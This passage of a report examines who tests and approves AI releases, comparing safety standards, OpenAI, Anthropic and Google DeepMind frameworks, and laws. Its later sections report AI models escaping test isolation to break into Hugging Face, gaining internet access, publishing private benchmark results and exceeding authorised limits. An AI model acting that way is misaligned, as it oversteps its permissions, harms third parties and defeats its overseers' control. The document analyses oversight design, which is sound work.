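In the invented case, the builders retested their own repair, which would break all of these rules. The table shows what different checkers would achieve.

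| Who retests the repair | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| The builders who made it | Not independent | Not independent |
| A colleague on the training team who did not work on it | Independent person | I1 |
| The evaluation team, under a different direct manager | Independent person, or department if it belongs to a separate one | I2 |
| A unit with its own management and budget and no part in the release decision, or a suitable outside body | Independent organisation | I3 |

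A model that helps someone spread a pathogen could lead to very many deaths, so IEC 61508 would call for an independent organisation to do the final assessment. A colleague at the next desk could keep the held-out prompts secret, but would meet only the standard's lowest level of independence. That level may be enough for a minor fault, such as a model sometimes giving clumsy advice about stretching.

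These rules deal mainly with the checker. Applying the nuclear rule's test of independence from cost and schedule would also reveal the launch manager's conflict of interest, but a company would still need to specify who could stop the release.

These standards apply to AI models only by analogy, and the analogy has limits. An engineer can often list the ways a brake controller might fail, but a general-purpose model may be dangerous in ways that nobody has thought to test. Expert committees also set the standards' levels of independence by judgement, not from experiments measuring how many more faults a separate department catches than a separate person.

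A strictly worded rule doesn't guarantee results either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had operated under the nuclear quality rule for decades. A few months earlier the regulator had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the regulator's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced its staff.

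### What accident reports can't show

Accident investigators begin with a failure and look for its causes, so they rarely study similar organisations that did not fail. Suppose 800 projects have checkers who depend on the builders, 200 have independent checkers, and 1 per cent of each group ends in disaster. Eight of the ten accident reports will describe dependent checkers. Independence makes no difference in this example, but someone who read only the reports could easily conclude that dependence causes disasters.

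The shuttle's own record shows how little a run of successes can settle. Between Challenger and Columbia, NASA flew 87 missions without losing a crew, while its safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. After Columbia it flew 22 more and lost none. Two losses in the first 113 flights suggest a risk of about 1.8 per cent each time. If nothing had improved, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been:

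(1 − 0.018)^22 ≈ 0.67

The safe flights are consistent with a successful reform, but they would also have been the most likely result without any reform.

Accident investigators judge decisions knowing how they turned out. The foam that fell during Atlantis's launch in 2002 looks like an obvious warning now, but at the time it was one of thousands of recorded problems, most of which never hurt anyone. The Columbia board had good reason to criticize NASA's handling of it, since the engineers had not found the cause. It is harder to say how many other shuttle flights a careful independent approver would have stopped, and how many of those would have landed safely anyway.

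Integrated teams get little credit when they work well. In May 2017, weeks before the first planned delivery of a 737 MAX, Boeing stopped flying all 21 aircraft in its test fleet because a supplier might have delivered faulty engine parts, and sent about 30 engines back for inspection. The House investigators mention this briefly in a long report about what Boeing did wrong. If Boeing had never built an unsafe aircraft, few people outside the company would have studied how its own managers decided to stop the flights.

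A mistaken objection wastes money and time, and these losses are just as easy to miss. If an independent office delays a safe launch, there is no wreckage to examine and usually no inquiry, so the office may never learn that it was wrong.

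## What company policies and laws say about who approves

Unlike IEC 61508, AI companies' safety policies have no scale for how independent an assessor must be. They detail which dangers to test for and usually name someone who makes the final decision, but they include little about who may run a test or who manages the testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three developers wrote that they intended to explore ways of holding themselves to account, such as oversight by a board or a third party.

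Some companies have since become more specific. The table compares three of them, using OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their documents since then. "Undisclosed" means the document does not give an answer.

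| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Company staff; team undisclosed | Company staff; team undisclosed | Company staff; team undisclosed |
| Who reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, with comments from outside experts | One or more of three councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The councils approve; whether anyone else must agree is undisclosed |
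| Who can reverse the decision | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | Undisclosed, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before it takes effect | Undisclosed |
| Whom the testers report to | Since July 2026, a vice-president of research and safety | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Whom the reviewers report to | Leadership appoints them; their managers are undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
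| Whom the deciders report to | The board | The board, for the chief executive; undisclosed for the officer | Undisclosed |

Meta and xAI disclose little about who approves releases. Meta's February 2025 framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team but doesn't name its members. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, so an employee can find out whom to approach about a bioweapons risk, but it doesn't identify who can stop a launch.

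### A release at OpenAI, from test to decision

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set out the role of the company's Preparedness team and introduced the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The current version, from April 2025, does not specify which team runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

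Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the results into a *Capabilities Report* and send it to the SAG. The SAG can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for further testing in a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

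The framework has two thresholds for each type of danger. In biology, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

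Staff describe those safeguards in a second document, the *Safeguards Report*. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The SAG can then recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence.

The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision to release or hold. OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. In 2024, Caputo described this weakness, in which the chief executive's advisers owe him their positions.

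If every release needed the SAG's consent, members could block a safe model indefinitely by asking for one more study, as a checker with no stake in the launch date might. The rule against filibusters prevents this, but it goes further than it needs to. OpenAI could have given the SAG a deadline and let leadership decide once it passed.

The SAG itself approves the *threat models*, descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when staff are unsure. As under ISO 26262, builders therefore can't get an easier check just by rating the danger of their own work as mild, although the SAG's members are company leaders whom they may know well.

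The framework would have improved the release in the invented case, but it might not have caught the faulty retest. The launch manager could not have approved the model herself unless the chief executive had designated her. The SAG would have received a report that the repair had cut failures from 12 in 200 to 1. The framework allows the builders to supply that number and doesn't require them to test the repair on fresh prompts. A careful SAG would ask where the prompts came from, and it has the right to seek an outside opinion, but a SAG with three launches to review that week might not ask.

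OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. For major releases, it also promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model. It does not expressly promise to disclose when leadership has rejected the SAG's advice.

### The May 2026 framework and later changes

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document adds little to the approval chain. It requires OpenAI to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date, taking account of the SAG's recommendations. It refers readers to the appendix of the older framework for details of who decides.

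The two documents set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the second definition but not the first. A sign-off therefore has to record which threshold the approver applied, because "acceptable risk" could refer to either.

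OpenAI has also reassigned the power to change its rules. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would approve a new framework with success criteria for launches. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes and its recommendation goes through the usual procedure, so the chief executive decides. Under the 2026 framework, the legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight". If oversight is weaker than approval, the people who must meet the safety standard also set it.

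A clause in OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. These conditions are sensible, but the leaders who decide whether the company has met them would also gain from a faster launch.

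Parts of the framework are now out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, and committed to halt development of such a model until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. In August 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model was possibly at that level in cybersecurity, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach broader than the existing framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the framework's 2025 announcement. Four weeks later OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

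The August changes include a stronger rule for stopping work. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to place the burden of proof in the same way. A release, by contrast, can go ahead on the chief executive's decision unless someone above him intervenes.

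### Whether OpenAI's board committee has the final say

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves final decisions to the chief executive and gives the SSC "visibility", but press accounts often describe the SSC as the body with power over releases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a statement by the Delaware attorney general that the committee can stop the release of a new product. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", including the right to control safety procedures and halt releases.

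Both descriptions can be true, because approving a release and halting one are separate powers. The chief executive's approval is enough for a launch to go ahead, and the published procedure does not require the SSC to sign off on each release. But if the SSC orders a halt, the chief executive can't overrule it.

The SSC's power has also grown. In September 2024, OpenAI gave it authority, shared with the full board, to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the April 2025 framework, the SSC could review decisions and demand reports, and the board could reverse a decision. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured promises about safety before agreeing not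 to oppose the change.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC within the nonprofit and provides for a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over safety and security actions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, also says the agreements give the nonprofit approval rights, including the power to halt a release. An approval right normally means that someone must ask for approval before acting. But OpenAI's May 2026 framework still refers to the 2025 appendix, and in November 2026 OpenAI described its safety decisions as "overseen" by the SSC. On the public evidence, the SSC has a strong veto but no routine sign-off, though the contract may require more than the public documents reveal.

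Requiring the SSC to sign off on every launch would not necessarily be much safer. Suppose OpenAI has 20 launches a year, the SSC would refuse two of them if it studied them closely, and its members have time to study five. If they choose those five at random, they will catch a bad launch only once every two years on average (2 × 5/20 = 0.5 a year). If they also had to sign off on the other 15, they would have to delay them or sign without studying them. The SSC would gain more from choosing well which launches to study, and for that it needs information from people who don't depend on the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI arranged for company leadership to brief the SSC on major releases, but also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams.

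The SSC's members also need some distance from the business. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit and the corporation had identical boards apart from Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC and sits only on the nonprofit's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this overlap undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the corporation's directors, because directors would have to remove themselves. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, did not sit on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This is an improvement, but the other nonprofit directors could still outvote those two.

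Another promise is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions. But the duty applies to directors, and under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a designee, who need not be a director, decides on releases. The promise would matter most when a disputed launch reached the board.

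Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. An unused veto may mean that the directors are weak, or that managers hold back launches they expect the directors to refuse. A public record of which launches the SSC had examined, and what it had asked for, would help distinguish between these explanations.

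### Anthropic's two approvers and its trust

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether training or release could go ahead. Staff first wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model needed stronger protection, another on its safeguards. Other employees reviewed the reports, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts. Before acting on a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the officer had to share it and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

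Read literally, this gives the officer a veto, because no approver can decide alone. OpenAI's SAG has no veto. But an approver who reports to the chief executive, or whose career depends on him, may be reluctant to use one. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, he is probably harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, and he knows the models extremely well. But he also owns part of the company and helps lead the research whose products he must judge. In the National Research Council committee's terms, he has the knowledge a good checker needs but little managerial or financial independence.

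The officer's other duties give the position more power and create potential conflicts of interest. Under the 2025 policy, the officer interpreted unclear passages, oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy, approved decisions about models, and received employees' reports that the company had broken the policy. An official at NASA's Johnson Space Center had similarly overlapping duties and ended up assessing his own work. Anthropic anticipated part of the problem and let complaints about the officer's conduct go to the board.

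The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, is further removed from the people who build the models. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising to a majority as the arrangement takes full effect. The trustees don't approve models. If they thought the chief executive was releasing dangerous ones, they could elect directors who would restrain or replace him, but that might take months even if a launch was days away.

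Anthropic also limited the trustees' independence by letting a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees act foolishly, since no one can vote them out the way shareholders vote out directors. The trustees can therefore oppose investors only as long as too few object to reach that majority.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones ahead without making the world safer, while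 the argument against it is that every developer can make this argument about its competitors.

Under the old policy, someone had to decide whether the safeguards met a standard, and the policy already set the consequence if they did not. Now an approver may also have to judge how far ahead the company is, how dangerous its rivals are and what a delay would achieve. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these, and the experiments on auditors suggest that a stake in the result does most harm to such judgements. The approver's independence therefore matters more under the new policy.

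Anthropic also added two kinds of public document, a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that sets out its plans for improving safety and a *Risk Report*, due every few months, that explains how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. In certain circumstances, Anthropic must have outside experts publicly review a Risk Report, with access to a version that has few or no redactions. These reviewers can embarrass the company if its reasoning is poor, but they don't approve the release. The 2025 policy had a different outside check, a roughly yearly review of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. A company can follow every procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion about a model, so the two reviews would catch different mistakes.

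### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind assigns approval to committees. Its framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, and sets alert thresholds below them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a plan for dealing with the risk. Under the February 2025 version, "appropriate" corporate bodies must review and approve that plan, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached a critical level only after the appropriate body accepts its safety case.

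These councils have more formal authority than OpenAI's SAG, because they approve plans rather than only advising. But the framework joins their names with "and/or", and it does not establish which council must approve a given model, whether one council's refusal is enough to stop a release, or whether a senior executive could overrule all three.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that its chief operating officer and its vice-president of responsibility co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. These leaders know the work closely. They also belong to the management that builds the models, so the councils are separate from individual product teams but not from the company's interest in a launch. The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to the parent company, which may give it more distance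 from a particular research team, though Google also wants to sell the product.

A revision in September 2025 extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses, after Google DeepMind recognised that a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous before any customer had access to it. This brings the approver in earlier. It also means that a council can delay tools the company's own researchers want, so the pressure to approve may come from those researchers instead of a sales department.

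### Legal duties to name someone responsible

Laws on AI safety can require a company to name who is responsible, to allow audits, or to separate the people who check its systems from the people who build them. A company can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. In the invented case, the company could have officially made the launch manager responsible and still let the builders judge their own retest.

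SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is looser and lets developers choose the approver. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. They must also describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

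Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, summarised the law to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The state can then enforce the company's own promises, with penalties that Fortune reported could run into millions of dollars. A company that publishes a strict approval chain therefore takes on more legal risk than one that publishes a vague chain. OpenAI's rule that leadership can decide without the SAG also lowers its legal risk, because skipping the SAG would not obviously break the framework.

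The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and to OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. Naming the responsible company lets a regulator know whom to sue, but it doesn't show an employee which manager accepted the risk of a particular model.

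The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific. The EU published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In that chapter, signatories commit to allocate responsibility for *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, at every level of the organisation. A company can satisfy the commitment by assigning four duties:

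- *Oversight* goes to the board, one of its committees or another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* goes to the executives who run the risky activities, such as research or product development.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance* goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseers on whether the system works.

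The last three closely match the three lines model that Schuett adapted for AI companies. The Code also calls for signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. NASA's safety office had a mandate for years but lacked most of these resources.

### Legal duties to separate the checker from the builder

Under the Code's one clear rule on separation, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for the core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research or product development.

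This rule is relevant to OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026, which placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Combining research and safety does not by itself break the rule, but if the vice-president is responsible for research, OpenAI needs somebody else to fill the monitoring role under the Code. It may already have such a person. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is only the public summary of the document that OpenAI prepares under the Code, mentions a chief compliance officer and a general counsel but does not state who monitors systemic risk.

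The Code's separation requirement also does not extend to sign-off. It keeps one senior monitoring executive out of the developers' chain of command, but it does not forbid developers to retest their own fixes or require the executive's consent to a release. Unlike ISO 26262, the Code does not require the person who runs the test to be independent of the developers. SB 53 does not require such independence even for the executive.

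A stricter law might require someone outside the builders' reporting line to run every final test. Such a rule would be easy to write for a large company, but a developer with 30 employees might have nobody suitable.

### Duties to be audited and the White House Accord

An audit examines finished work, so a company can be audited and still have a badly arranged sign-off, which the audit can reveal later. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to publish how much those assessors were involved with a new model. A developer that used none could report that.

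California's AB 1405, in the form the State Assembly passed in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. The public could then see who the auditors are, but enrolment would not create demand for audits or change who pays the auditors, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

The EU Code calls for independent outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the most capable models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for suitable evaluators but can't find any. This testing is separate from the assurance duty, which covers whether the company's whole process for managing risk is adequate. The label "independently assessed" could describe either one, so a reader needs to check which took place.

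In the United States, the most prominent promise of outside review is a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could have both the auditor and the committee and still let its launch manager approve a model.

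The Accord has still had some effect. When OpenAI named its first four outside assessors in November, it linked the programme to its commitment under the Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also faced public pressure after its agents broke into another company's systems, so the Accord may have influenced the timing or wording more than the decision to appoint assessors.

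### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override, or *pre-empt*, these state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to weaken state regulation through an executive order in December 2025. It created a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them with a national standard. The order could not cancel SB 53, because a president can't repeal a state law. Overriding it would take an act of Congress or a successful court case.

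The White House has also hesitated over federal review. In May 2026, Trump dropped an order on the day he was due to sign it. According to CIO Dive, the order would have let federal agencies review models before release if the developers agreed. The Accord does not make up for the lack of federal review, and as a voluntary agreement it can't override state law. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI treats California's requirements as binding, and in November the state sued OpenAI over incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. Whatever a developer has promised the president, it is accountable to California if it departs from its published safety framework, unless Congress or the courts decide otherwise.

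## Release decisions and reorganisations in AI companies

OpenAI's published rules let the chief executive release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and let the board reverse that decision. It is hard to find out how often either happens, because AI companies rarely publish their sign-offs. Outsiders usually hear about a decision because the company announced it, an employee leaked it or something went wrong, so some kinds of decision are more likely to become public than others. An executive who delays a launch for safety has good reason to mention it, and an employee who lost an argument may call a reporter. Almost nobody has a reason to publicise a case in which a checker raised a concern, got a good answer the same afternoon and agreed to the launch.

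The decisions on record can show how an approval went wrong, but not how often that happens. Most of the records also leave out at least one basic fact: who checked the safety claim, who approved it, or whom those people answered to.

### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI had been closing and moving safety teams for two years before it merged safety with research. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts. The AGI Readiness team closed that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission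 Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and sent its members to other divisions, according to Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.

These teams mainly did research and gave advice, so closing them did not by itself change who signed off on a release, but it did scatter the people best placed to contest a safety claim. Leike's complaint is serious because he saw decisions from the inside, though it is one side's account of an internal dispute. A company may struggle to keep any team together once both its leaders have resigned.

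OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the same month that Superalignment ended. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported at the time that the committee's leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on his own company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter has since become chair.

### The merger of July 2026

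Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* on 10 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation. Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams now report to her. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job on an interim basis and also reports to Glaese, according to WIRED. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

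Chen gave staff two reasons. He wanted safety work to be part of building the most advanced models, so that it could influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier. He also wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", with much shorter release cycles.

His point about speed has some merit. Suppose an outside reviewer needs two weeks to understand a new model well enough to test it properly. Those two weeks take up about 8 per cent of the release cycle if the company releases a model every six months, but about half if it releases one every month. A safety researcher who has worked on the model since training began already understands it well enough to start testing.

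But shorter cycles also raise the pressure on whoever might ask for a delay. Critics of the merger argued in The Next Web that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, made the same objection by tracing the reporting line. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of work and the researchers disagree, Glaese can settle the argument, and if she can't, Chen can, but both are responsible for research. A head of safety with a different boss could take the disagreement to someone with no stake in the model's schedule.

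It is less clear how much of a check on development OpenAI had before the merger. Heidecke's organisation already included both people who worked on model alignment and reward systems, which shape how a model behaves, and people who tested for dangerous capabilities. According to The Next Web, the merger was also the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. In the formal approval process, the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations and the company's leadership still decides, but the merger changed who manages the people whose findings reach that group.

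Glaese's experience leading alignment work further complicates the objection, because she may be harder on a weak safety claim than an executive from outside the field would be. But a company that relies on her experience gets good checking for as long as she holds the job and her managers support her.

Heidecke's exit doesn't settle the matter either. The timing suggests that the merger played a part, but people often leave when a reorganisation shrinks their job, whether or not they think it is a mistake. He was one of several to leave. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Joshua Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.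 Any new structure disrupts work at first, because people give the models less attention while they work out whom they report to.

### Who approved the tests before the Hugging Face breach

The merger became public the day before OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, during internal tests of hacking ability, the models escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the company's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

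The decision that mattered was to run the tests with those safeguards reduced and that degree of isolation. There was no launch to approve, and a review that began shortly before release would have come too late. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. That month OpenAI also disclosed that it had withdrawn another internal model over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had gained access to the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private.

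Months before the breach, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages, report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that the employees were told the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. They had no authority to halt the work, and those who did cited the release schedule. This resembles events at NASA before the loss of Columbia, though the account comes from the employees' side and doesn't prove that the measures they wanted would have prevented this attack.

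That exchange happened under the old structure, so the July merger can't explain it. A separate safety department might not have helped. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If so, even with complete independence from research, Heidecke could still have lacked the authority to change how the company isolated its tests.

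Some of the blame may have little to do with reporting lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Frenkel and colleagues that the company seemed to have very bad security and careless training practices. A company can have both problems however its reporting lines are arranged.

### Pauses in training and a shelved release

Critics of the merger would have predicted that the new structure would rarely stop anything. Within three months, it had stopped work several times.

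In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It also halted research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It admitted that the new standards caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

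OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Reason | Had outsiders already seen the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
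| Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The breach, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking | Yes, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same | Yes |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got past network controls during training | Not this escape, but other incidents were in the news |
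| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests of whether the model kept to its authorised limits | Apparently not |

The last column matters because a company that has just attacked another one by accident will probably stop and look at its systems, whoever its safety staff report to. Suppose an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that the merger weakened OpenAI's checkers. Suppose also that after a public disaster, weakened checkers would get a pause 80 per cent of the time and strong ones 95 per cent. A pause should then lower the observer's estimate that the checkers were weakened only to about 46 per cent. If nobody outside knew about the problem, weakened checkers might get a pause 20 per cent of the time and strong ones 60 per cent, and a pause would lower the estimate to 25 per cent.

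These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the merged structure than the August pauses. An internal test run went badly, and the company gave up a launch. But the decision became public about a week after the September escape, when OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny, and an executive who expected another scandal would have had good commercial reasons to hold the model back.

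It is also unclear who argued for what. The safety staff may have recommended holding GPT-6.1 Astra and Chen may have agreed at once, which is how he said integration would work. Or the researchers may have wanted to launch, and Altman or the board refused. The announcement would look the same in either case, but the first would be evidence for the merger and the second for having an approver outside research.

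Even the reasons for a pause can be uncertain. IT之家's November report, based on OpenAI's own account, attributes the September halt to the model that escaped during training. Its September report links the halt to a growing number of reports of AI agents reaching sensitive systems. Both could have contributed, but only a fault the company found itself is evidence about its checkers, since a pause prompted by news coverage is evidence about its critics instead. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that its changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach and were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable.

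Under the merged structure, OpenAI also approved a launch that a more cautious structure might have delayed. It classified the original GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, as AFP reported. The restrictions may have made that release reasonable. To judge the structure fairly, an outsider would need to know which objections were raised before both decisions and how leadership answered them.

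### Vetoes over training runs

The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September give the public more detail on how the company wants to handle these arguments. The head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run.

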